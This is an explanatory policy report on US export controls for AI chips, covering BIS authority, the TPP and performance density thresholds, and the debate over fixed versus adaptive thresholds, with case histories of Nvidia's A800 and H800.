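# Fixed and adaptive export controls on AI chips: how the rules can be updated as technology and markets change

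## What US chip export rules control and how chips are measured

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips used to train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models, with the stated aim of stopping China from using American computing power for weapons and surveillance. An exporter needs a government licence to ship a chip to certain countries if its computing power reaches a set threshold, but usually doesn't need one for a chip below it. Chips improve every year or two, and a fixed control keeps the same threshold for years despite those improvements. An adaptive control includes a procedure or formula for updating the threshold.

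### The agency and its powers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the export rules for "dual-use" goods (commercial goods with military uses). It gets this authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of that year's defence bill. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), the Act restored the President's power to control dual-use exports without declaring a national emergency. BIS also chairs the process through which other departments, including Defense, take part in decisions.

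The Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, requires the President to control exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, whether by Americans or foreigners. This matters because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced AI chips that American companies design. BIS extends its rules to foreign factories through the "foreign direct product" rule, which applies American law to items made abroad with American technology or equipment. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the best-known case, in which the first Trump administration used this rule in 2020 to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

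ECRA also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft and collect comments before a rule takes effect. BIS has issued most of its chip controls as interim final rules, which apply before the agency considers public comments. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials answered industry complaints about this practice by arguing that a six-month delay to the 2022 controls would have given buyers in China time to stockpile. BIS can also skip publication and send a company an "is informed" letter, a notice that certain of its exports now need a licence. BIS does not always write the rules it publishes. Its press release on the latest rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

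### Licences, thresholds and review policies

A licence is BIS's permission to make a specified export to a named recipient. Under the U.S. Code, BIS may attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it. BIS may not charge for an application, and Congress says there that it wants officials to generally decide within 30 days.

The regulations set a threshold that determines which chips need a licence. A separate licence review policy determines how officials judge applications. Depending on the policy, they may presume denial, presume approval, or weigh each case on its facts. What people call a ban on selling chips to China is legally a licence requirement combined with a presumption of denial.

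CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrated the difference with an example under the October 2023 rules. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, needed a licence for any shipment to Saudi Arabia. BIS would probably approve the licence if the buyer there was a subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud, but would probably refuse it if the buyer was a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. The chip, destination and threshold were the same in both cases, so the different outcomes came from the review policy.

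Officials can therefore loosen or tighten the controls without changing the threshold. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened them by moving exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporting an H200 to China still required a licence.

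### Measuring a chip

The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP). The definition appears in the control text that BIS reprinted in February 2025, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each of these operations computes A × B + C, and they make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying speed by bit length puts both on one scale.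 In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give a TPP of 4,800.

For the H100 the calculation runs as follows.

1. Nvidia's specifications for the fastest version of the chip give a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for "sparse" data, where the chip skips over zeros, but the definition of TPP uses the lower, dense figure.
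2. Nvidia's figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so it equals 2 × MacTOPS. (MacTOPS itself is about 495.)
3. Multiplying by the bit length gives 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.
4. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. At 8 bits the H100 runs about twice as fast on numbers half as long, and the answer is again about 15,800.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or about 16,000 TPP per chip.

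Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies, the silicon that does the computing. Only dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area, which in practice means those made with processes of about 16 nanometres or below. Separate memory stacks do not count. The H100's logic die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. CSET describes the measure as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, since better designs and manufacturing processes fit more computation into each square millimetre.

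Both figures are based on a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic performance, which it rarely reaches if data arrive too slowly. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. BIS calls it "total DRAM bandwidth" and defines it as the combined rate, in gigabytes per second, across all the chip's memory chips. CSIS notes that a processor costing tens of thousands of dollars does nothing while it waits for memory, and nobody who buys 100,000 of them can afford that. The memory limit is often most severe when a trained model is answering users, because the chip must read much of the model from memory for each piece of text it produces.

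Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with everything outside its package, counting both directions. It matters most in training, which companies spread across thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. The October 2022 controls included an interconnect test, which BIS dropped a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips for China to avoid it. Neither interconnect bandwidth nor memory bandwidth now helps determine whether an AI chip needs a licence, although memory bandwidth affects which review policy applies to shipments to China.

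### The tests in category 3A090

BIS's Commerce Control List gives each category of controlled goods a code. AI chips of every type fall under 3A090, including graphics processors, Google's tensor processing units and custom-built accelerators. Related entries cover the computers that contain them. The following tests apply to chips that companies design or market for data centres.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
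|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. The lower thresholds also depend on performance density, which is TPP divided by logic die area. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 and a logic die area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 6.0 and falls under a.2. If the same TPP were spread over 800 square millimetres, the density would be 3.0 and the chip would fall under b.1. At 1,600 square millimetres, the density would be 1.5 and 3A090 would not cover the chip.

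In effect, a.2 lowers the main threshold for small chips. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a die of 811 square millimetres has a density of 5.92, which is the a.2 limit, so smaller chips reach that limit at a lower TPP. A chip with a die of 500 square millimetres reaches it at a TPP of 2,960. CSET thinks officials feared that Chinese companies would train large models on greater numbers of weaker chips. Simply lowering the TPP threshold to 1,600 would have covered those chips, but also obsolete data-centre chips and gaming cards that BIS did not want to control.

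The rules for paragraph b chips are less strict than those for paragraph a chips. Under a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, an exporter can send a paragraph b chip to most destinations without a licence, and to China after applying to BIS at least 25 days before shipment. Gaming chips and others not meant for data centres fall outside the tests if their TPP is below 4,800, and qualify for the same exception if it is higher. CSET gives Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card as an example of a chip that qualifies for the exception. A manufacturer cannot avoid the controls by putting several weak chips on one circuit board, because BIS counts the board's total performance.

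Chip factories lack the technology to work out TPP or density from the design files customers send them. Since January 2025, BIS has therefore required them to presume that any advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise, for instance through a statement from an approved designer or a transistor count below 30 billion. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises automatically to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The TPP and density thresholds have no scheduled increases, and the 4,800 figure dates from October 2022.

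### Countries, memory and machines

The 2022 controls restricted chip sales to China and Macau. A year later, BIS extended them to 43 more countries by CSET's count, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. These countries and Macau face the strictest rules. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns. Shipments there need a licence, but BIS has generally presumed approval if no company from a D:5 country or Macau is involved. Israel and Cyprus are in these groups but are exempt as friendly states.

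If the rules covered only a chip's destination, a Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this loophole in 2023 by applying the licence requirement to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips go. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) then extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for smugglers to divert chips. Companies with American headquarters can still ship to their own operations there if the exporter files reports. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions in which BIS has approved every party beforehand.

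Separate controls cover what China would need to make its own AI chips, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. CSIS cites an estimate that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. BIS measures HBM by memory bandwidth density, the bandwidth divided by the area of the stack or package, and controls anything above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Some older HBM can still go to China, provided the buyer does not put it into AI chips.

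The rules also control chipmaking equipment. BIS bars exports of the most advanced machines to all of China. It restricts a much longer list of tools, useful for making both old and new chips, based on who the buyer is and what the factory makes. The restrictions on these tools depend on buyers answering honestly, and industry sources told CSIS that Chinese chipmakers had used shell companies to get around them. Equipment controls matter when setting any threshold for finished chips because they affect how good China's own chips can become.

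### The main published rules, October 2022 to November 2026

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) establishes the controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China.
- October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security drops the interconnect test, adds performance density and extends the chip controls to more than 40 further countries.
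- December 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and controls on the weights (the learned numbers) of certain AI models.
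- January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security makes chip factories presume that advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a.
- May 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced.
- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security opens case-by-case review for sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200.
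- November 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security requires licences for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, adds five countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

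## Fixed thresholds and the case for keeping them

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first controls on AI chips, President Biden's national security adviser set out the thinking behind them in a speech (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, and that this approach no longer fitted the strategic environment. He said the country now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

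He drew partly on the sanctions imposed on Russia earlier that year. He said that they had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and that this showed export controls could wear down an adversary as well as keep new technology from it. The speech gave a goal but no numerical threshold, which BIS set in October at a TPP of 4,800. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the 2022 rule as a ban on sending China any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, which was released in 2020.

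Taken literally, the goal of the largest possible lead would require a threshold of zero. A fixed threshold instead lets China buy older chips and relies on American progress to widen the lead.

### How the gap grows when the threshold stays still

Let F be the performance of the best American chip, C that of the best Chinese chip, and T the export threshold. Under a sliding scale, officials raise T as F rises, so the ratio F/T stays roughly constant. If T never moves, F/T grows exactly as fast as F does. Suppose F starts at F₀ and grows by a factor g each year. After t years:

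F/T = (F₀/T) × gᵗ

If the best American chip starts at twice the threshold and g is 1.5, the ratio rises to 3 after one year and 4.5 after two, without any new rule.

Nvidia's chips since 2020 show the effect at T = 4,800.

| Chip | Year | TPP | F/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| H100 | 2022 | about 15,800 | 3.3 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | about 40,000 | 8.3 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | about 56,000 | 11.7 |
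| Rubin | 2026 | 100,000 to 200,000 | 21 to 42 |

Nvidia's specifications for the A100 give 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The Blackwell chips reach their highest TPP on 4-bit numbers. The B300 performs about 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 14,000 × 4 = 56,000. For Rubin, Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* reports 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which would make the TPP 200,000. If that is a sparse figure, it would be twice the dense one that TPP uses, and the TPP would be 100,000.

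Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimated g from a much larger sample. They collected the specifications of 102 data-centre chips that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each measure. Peak speed on 16-bit numbers grew by 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Among only the best chips of each year, it grew by 69% a year.

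Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, had earlier estimated that chip performance grew by only 36% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference to Epoch AI's method, which included about 170 devices, some rarely used for AI, and separated ordinary processing cores from tensor cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the matrix arithmetic in AI. Because TPP counts a chip's highest result at any bit length, Del Sozzo and colleagues' estimate, which includes tensor cores, is closer to what the export rules measure.

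The table gives almost the same rate. TPP rose 11.2-fold in the five years from the A100 to the B300, or about 62% a year. The match is partly luck, because Nvidia gave the B300 unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic. Calculated from 8-bit performance, the B300's TPP would be 36,000 and the growth rate about 48% a year.

Analysts who use a different T get different ratios. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that the H100 and H200 exceed the current thresholds almost tenfold, and its *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* puts the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China, more than 18 times above them. These figures fit a threshold of 1,600, the level at which the rules start to cover chips with high performance density. Using 1,600 triples every ratio in the table but doesn't change the growth rate.

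### The argument and the bill

The case for leaving T alone rests on four claims.

1. American chips keep improving, so the lead grows without any new decision.
2. Chipmakers and their customers know the limit years ahead and can plan around it.
3. Officials have fewer chances to trade the limit away in talks with companies or with Beijing.
4. The rule costs little to run, because nobody has to measure both countries' chips again each year and argue about the result.

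The clearest proposal built on this reasoning is the U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025), which three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced on 4 December 2025. It would require a licence to send an "advanced integrated circuit" to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to any company with its headquarters there, and would order the Commerce Secretary to refuse every application. The definition covers any chip in category 3A090, and the bill would put that category's TPP and performance density thresholds into law. It would also add three tests that 3A090 lacks:

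- memory bandwidth of 4,100 gigabytes per second or more;
- interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second or more;
- memory and interconnect bandwidth that add up to 5,000 or more.

The Secretary could not change these numbers for 30 months. After that, a change would need a majority vote of the interdepartmental End-User Review Committee and a briefing to Congress. The bill would also freeze the formulas for TPP and performance density as they stood the day before enactment, so BIS could not loosen the limit by redefining them. Read literally, the bill would still let BIS tighten the controls during the freeze, because any chip officials added to 3A090 would also fall under the definition.

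The sponsors set the limits slightly above the specifications of the H20, the best chip that Nvidia had recently been selling to China. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370, memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second and interconnect bandwidth of 900. According to Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act*, the H20 and AMD's MI308 would have remained the best processors these companies could offer in China for the whole period. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025) described the bill as an attempt to codify existing restrictions. The bill would go further than those restrictions by ending the licence exception for sending paragraph b data-centre chips to China.

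If Congress had passed the SAFE Chips Act on the day of its introduction, the freeze would have lasted until June 2028. Over those 30 months, F/T would have risen 3.4-fold at 62% growth a year, or 2.2-fold at Epoch AI's slower 36%. Congress did not act on the bill, and the bill tracker Congress Docket's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) lists nothing after its referral to the Senate Banking Committee that same day. A shorter freeze, the AI Overwatch Act, has got further. Congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, and it would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). At 62% a year, the performance of American chips roughly doubles in that time.

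### Whether the lead really grows by itself

F/T measures the American lead only if China can get nothing better than the threshold allows. A Chinese buyer will choose the better of what the United States permits and what China makes, so the lead in performance per chip is closer to this:

lead = F / max(C, T)

While the best Chinese-made chips perform below a fixed export threshold, the American lead grows at the full rate of American progress. Once they pass the threshold, the lead is the ratio of the best American chips' performance to theirs, and the threshold no longer affects it.

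C has already passed 4,800. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives Huawei's Ascend 910C a TPP of 12,032, two and a half times the threshold. China did not make all of that chip, as Epoch AI notes that a teardown found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. But Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, depends much more on Chinese factories, and its 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second give it a TPP of 8,000. The B300's TPP is about 4.7 times the 910C's and 7 times the 950's, so the ratio of 11.7 in the table overstates the American lead.

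Defenders of the controls answer that F/C is growing too. McGuire compared the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025 and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones. He projected that they would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI later estimated a ratio of about 17.5 for 2027. Both forecasts take the companies' plans largely at face value.

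Even if the forecasts are right, they are weak evidence for a fixed threshold for finished chips. McGuire attributes Huawei's slow progress to restrictions by the United States and its allies on sales of chipmaking machines, which prevent SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from going much beyond a 7-nanometre process. Those restrictions hold C down whether BIS keeps T at 4,800 or raises it. A rising F/C is therefore evidence for keeping the equipment controls.

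The stronger reply is that China cannot make many chips, and a country's computing power depends on the number of its chips as well as their quality. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Measured by TPP, Huawei's chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling in ten times China's domestic memory supply in 2028 would raise it only to about 11%.

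Under these conditions, American chips matter to China even when Huawei makes comparable ones. McGuire considers a scenario in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, so these sales would add around three million H100 equivalents, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output. McGuire concludes that China would gain more computing power that year than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

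This is a good argument for refusing large sales of H200s, but it only partly supports a fixed threshold, because the threshold does not limit quantity. The SAFE Chips Act would let Nvidia sell any number of H20s. A million of them would add about 150,000 H100 equivalents, a sixth of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Anyone who thinks China's chip shortage is the main American advantage has reason to want an even lower T, or a limit on total computing power in addition to T.

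Critics add that a frozen threshold speeds up the development of alternatives. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that restrictions give the restricted country a powerful incentive to develop them, and point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly used a few thousand H800s and made up for their slow connections with clever programming. They also cite Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery, which failed to stop the technology from reaching the United States and continental Europe. They see little evidence that a performance gap created by controls lasts long. Defenders answer that textile machines did not depend on a supply chain as narrow as the one for advanced chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The defenders' answer is convincing for this decade but less so beyond it, since Huawei plans to start stacking layers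 of circuitry in 2030 to get around the limits of its factories.

The freeze would also leave American companies with increasingly outdated chips to sell in China. Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, and McGuire expects the Ascend 960 to become its first chip to beat the H200, in late 2027. If the SAFE Chips Act had become law in 2025, Nvidia would still have been offering the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, when the freeze ended in 2028, while Huawei would have had a chip with a TPP of about 16,000. Few Chinese companies would want the H20 if they could get the Huawei chip. The bill's sponsors may not see this as a loss, but a fixed threshold gradually comes to have the same effect as a complete ban, including the lost revenue.

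### What the threshold leaves unmeasured

Growth in arithmetic speed widens F/T. Memory bandwidth has improved much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that it grew by about 23% a year, doubling every 3.41 years. At these rates, arithmetic speed rises more than 11-fold over five years and memory bandwidth less than 3-fold.

The American lead is smaller on memory. The B300 performs nearly seven times as many 4-bit operations per second as the Ascend 950, but has only twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, the version with faster memory (8 against 4 terabytes per second). Epoch AI also compares prices, assuming about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, while the two chips tie on memory bandwidth per dollar. The Huawei price is a guess, so the tie is approximate. Still, the lead that T protects may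 be small for work limited by memory.

The gap between chips is smaller when price is taken into account. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the TPP of the B300 at 23.6 times that of the H20, but its TPP per dollar at only 5.16 times as much. Newer chips are faster partly because they are bigger, and their prices have risen with their size. A buyer who can get enough weaker chips, and can power and connect them, pays about five times as much for the same TPP, which a government may be willing to do. Huawei already follows this strategy with its CloudMatrix system, which links 384 chips where a comparable Nvidia rack links 72. Limits on individual chips don't restrict the size of such systems.

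Defenders can respond by limiting more measures, as the SAFE Chips Act does with memory and interconnect bandwidth, which closes the most obvious loophole. Rubin's memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second is more than five times the bill's limit of 4.1 terabytes per second, so a fixed limit on memory bandwidth would also give the United States a growing lead, though a slower-growing one. At the measured rate of 23% a year, the gap in memory bandwidth would increase by about two-thirds over the 30-month freeze, while the gap in TPP more than tripled. On large systems, McGuire's reply is again about quantity. Even on generous assumptions, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its racks.

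### When the threshold reaches gaming cards

Nvidia's gaming graphics cards improve along with its data-centre chips. If the best gaming card has a fraction s of the performance F of the best data-centre chip, it reaches the threshold T when F/T reaches 1/s. The growth in F/T that widens the lead therefore also brings consumer products under a rule that officials wrote for data centres.

This happened almost immediately with Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in October 2022, the month of the first controls. Its peak of about 330 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers gives it a TPP of about 5,300, a third of the H100's. With s at one third, the card crosses the threshold once F/T reaches 3, and F/T was then 3.3. The card escaped the controls because the 2022 rule covered only chips that also had a fast interconnect, which it lacked. When BIS dropped the interconnect test in October 2023,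 the RTX 4090 came under the licence requirement, and Nvidia began selling a slightly slower version in China with a TPP below 4,800.

The RTX 4090's successor, the RTX 5090, followed in January 2025 with a TPP of about 6,700, a third higher than the A100's. TPP rose by 27% from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 in a little over two years, or about 11% a year, far slower than in data-centre chips. If that rate continued, a cheaper card at half the threshold today would take six or seven years to reach it, so a fixed threshold would cover consumer products only gradually.

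Defenders of fixed thresholds reply that consumer products can be exempted by purpose. BIS did this in 2023 with a licence exception for chips not meant for data centres. The SAFE Chips Act has a broader exclusion. None of its limits apply to chips that their makers did not design or market for data centres, so a gaming card would stay exempt however fast it became.

Because of the exemption, T no longer limits everything China can buy. The best exempt card already exceeds T by 40%, and the gap will grow as long as gaming cards improve. Officials must also judge what a chip is for, which is less certain than reading a number from a specification sheet, and a company can put gaming cards into servers however they are marketed. Defenders can fairly answer that these cards are poorly suited to training large models because they exchange data with one another much more slowly than data-centre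 chips do. The exemption seems tolerable while this remains true, but it would need revisiting if a gaming card ever gained fast connections.

### Predictability, bargaining and cost

A fixed threshold gives companies certainty only if the rules around it also stay fixed, and they have not. The threshold has stayed at 4,800, but the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy has changed repeatedly. Until October 2023 it was the H800, which matched the H100's TPP and avoided the controls through a slower interconnect. The next rule barred it, and the H20 took its place with less than a sixth of the performance. The government later required a licence for the H20 and approved only limited quantities. In December 2025, the administration agreed to allow sales of the H200, on condition that the government collects 25% of the proceeds. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this decision alone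 cut the gap between the best American chip and the best exportable one from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

The same history weakens the claim that a fixed threshold leaves officials less to negotiate. A threshold that only triggers a licence requirement still lets them bargain over each new chip. The President refused China the B30A during trade negotiations and then approved the H200, both while the threshold was in place. McGuire thinks China's refusal to import the H20 was almost certainly an attempt to bargain for better chips.

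Supporters of the SAFE Chips Act answer that Congress should fix the licence review policy together with the threshold. If licences had to be refused for 30 months, there would be no terms to negotiate, and chipmakers and Chinese buyers could plan accordingly. After the 30 months, the executive branch could update the limits "as it sees fit", according to the sponsors' own summary (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2025). Companies plan new chips and data centres over longer periods than that, so they would have to guess at the policy that followed.

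Writing the limit into law also moves the bargaining to Congress. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* recounts how Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied in 2025 to strip another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Tiahrt, a former congressman, urged legislators to leave such provisions out again to avoid harming the chip industry. This bargaining is at least public and infrequent. The defenders are right if they mean that a statute makes deals over individual chips harder, but they overstate their case if they mean that it ends the bargaining.

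The claim that fixed thresholds save administrative work is the hardest of the four to test. BIS saves some work by leaving T alone, because with an adjustable threshold someone has to measure F or C, check the companies' figures and defend the result. A single change can also require a detailed justification. Under the SAFE Chips Act, for example, the Secretary would have to brief two congressional committees before altering any limit, explaining the reasons for the change and its likely effects on Chinese AI companies, China's military and cyber capabilities, and the American advantage in computing.

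The threshold T is only a small part of the rule. While T stayed the same, BIS kept adding other provisions, which officials had to draft and companies had to learn. Much of this work resulted from keeping T fixed, as Nvidia designed chips to fall below it and gaming cards came to exceed it. It is unclear whether a moving threshold would have required fewer rules, and defenders of a fixed one can reasonably argue that officials would have had to deal with workarounds under any design.

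BIS has continued to set fixed thresholds. Its November 2026 rule on remote access still defines the chips it covers by category 3A090. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, which equals about 214 B300s or between 60 and 120 Rubin chips.

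## Policy lag: the time between a new chip and a new rule

BIS can change a fixed threshold at any time, but doing so takes time. Policy lag is the interval between a change in technology or markets and the rule change that responds to it. During that interval, companies can sell whatever the old rule allows. Twice since 2022, Nvidia has designed chips for China that fell just outside the controls in force. The government took nearly a year to close the first gap and about 17 months to close the second.

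### Where the time goes

The lag is the sum of four periods:

lag = noticing + deciding + drafting + taking effect

1. Noticing: officials learn that a chip, or a new use of chips, defeats the purpose of a rule.
2. Deciding: BIS, the other departments that share its decisions and often the White House agree to act.
3. Drafting: officials write the text, consult technical advisers and publish.
4. Taking effect: exporters get time to prepare, often 30 days.

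BIS can shorten drafting by sending an "is informed" letter, and it can make an interim final rule effective immediately. Better technical staff would help it notice new chips sooner. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress proposed that the White House assign a team to forecast chip and model capabilities and advise on the technical limits in export rules.

None of these tools makes officials decide faster. One commenter on the October 2022 rule warned that Chinese companies could rent restricted computing power from data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was still evaluating a regulatory response, and it asked cloud providers for comments. It issued its rule on remote access three years later.

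A month spent drafting a rule can do more harm than a month in which nobody has noticed the gap in the existing rules, because buyers who hear of a coming rule stock up. According to the Institute for Progress, plans for the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months early, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

### Stale numbers and wrong measures

A threshold is stale when it limits the right quantity at the wrong value. For example, an older BIS control on whole computers limits their combined performance, measured in "weighted teraflops". One commenter on the 2022 rule noted that this limit was about to rise from 29 to 70. Computers had become faster, and BIS only needed to change the number.

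A threshold uses the wrong measure when the quantity it limits no longer tracks how useful a chip is. Gupta and Reddie (2023), in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, gave the example of the WSE-2, a chip from the American company Cerebras that fills a whole silicon wafer and has 123 times as many cores as Nvidia's A100. The October 2022 rule tested how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, which matters little when all the data and computation fit on one chip. Gupta and Reddie concluded that Cerebras could export the WSE-2 without a licence, although it rivalled Nvidia's chips at some tasks, such as running image-recognition networks. The rule covered only chips that met both the interconnect test and an arithmetic test, whereas they described the tests as alternatives. The gap was therefore wider than they thought, because any chip with a slow interconnect was exempt.

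Replacing a flawed measure takes more work than updating an outdated threshold. Officials need to work out what makes a chip useful and write definitions that engineers can apply, and exporters need time to reclassify their products. In 2022, BIS set its limit on arithmetic speed in "operations" per second without defining an operation, and commenters pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS worked with one of its technical advisory committees on the more precise formula for TPP that it adopted a year later.

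### The A800 and H800, 2022 to 2023

BIS set its October 2022 limits almost exactly at the specifications of Nvidia's A100. A chip needed a licence for China only if its processing performance reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, the exact speed of the A100's interconnect. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) records that the interconnect test also covered chips that could be programmed to reach that rate.

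Nvidia's A800 kept the processing speed of the A100 but had a slower interconnect, which ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Euronews (2022) quoted an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. Production had begun in the third quarter of 2022. That could mean the calendar quarter or Nvidia's financial quarter, which ended in late October, but in either case the replacement was ready before the rule or within weeks of it. By early November at least two major Chinese server makers were offering the A800, one of them in a product that it had earlier advertised with the A100. In March 2023 Nvidia made the same change to its newer H100 and called the result the H800.

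| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Licence for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | no | yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | yes | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 300 | no | yes |

The H800's interconnect rate in the table comes from CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. Other published specifications give 400, which is also below the limit.

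Slowing the interconnect between chips can delay training much less than slowing their arithmetic by the same factor. Suppose that chips spend nine-tenths of each training step on arithmetic and one-tenth exchanging results. Cutting the interconnect speed to a third would triple the exchange time and make the whole step take 1.2 times as long, whereas cutting the arithmetic speed to a third would make it take 2.8 times as long. The proportions vary with the model and the size of the cluster, and programmers can reduce the exchange by reorganising the work.

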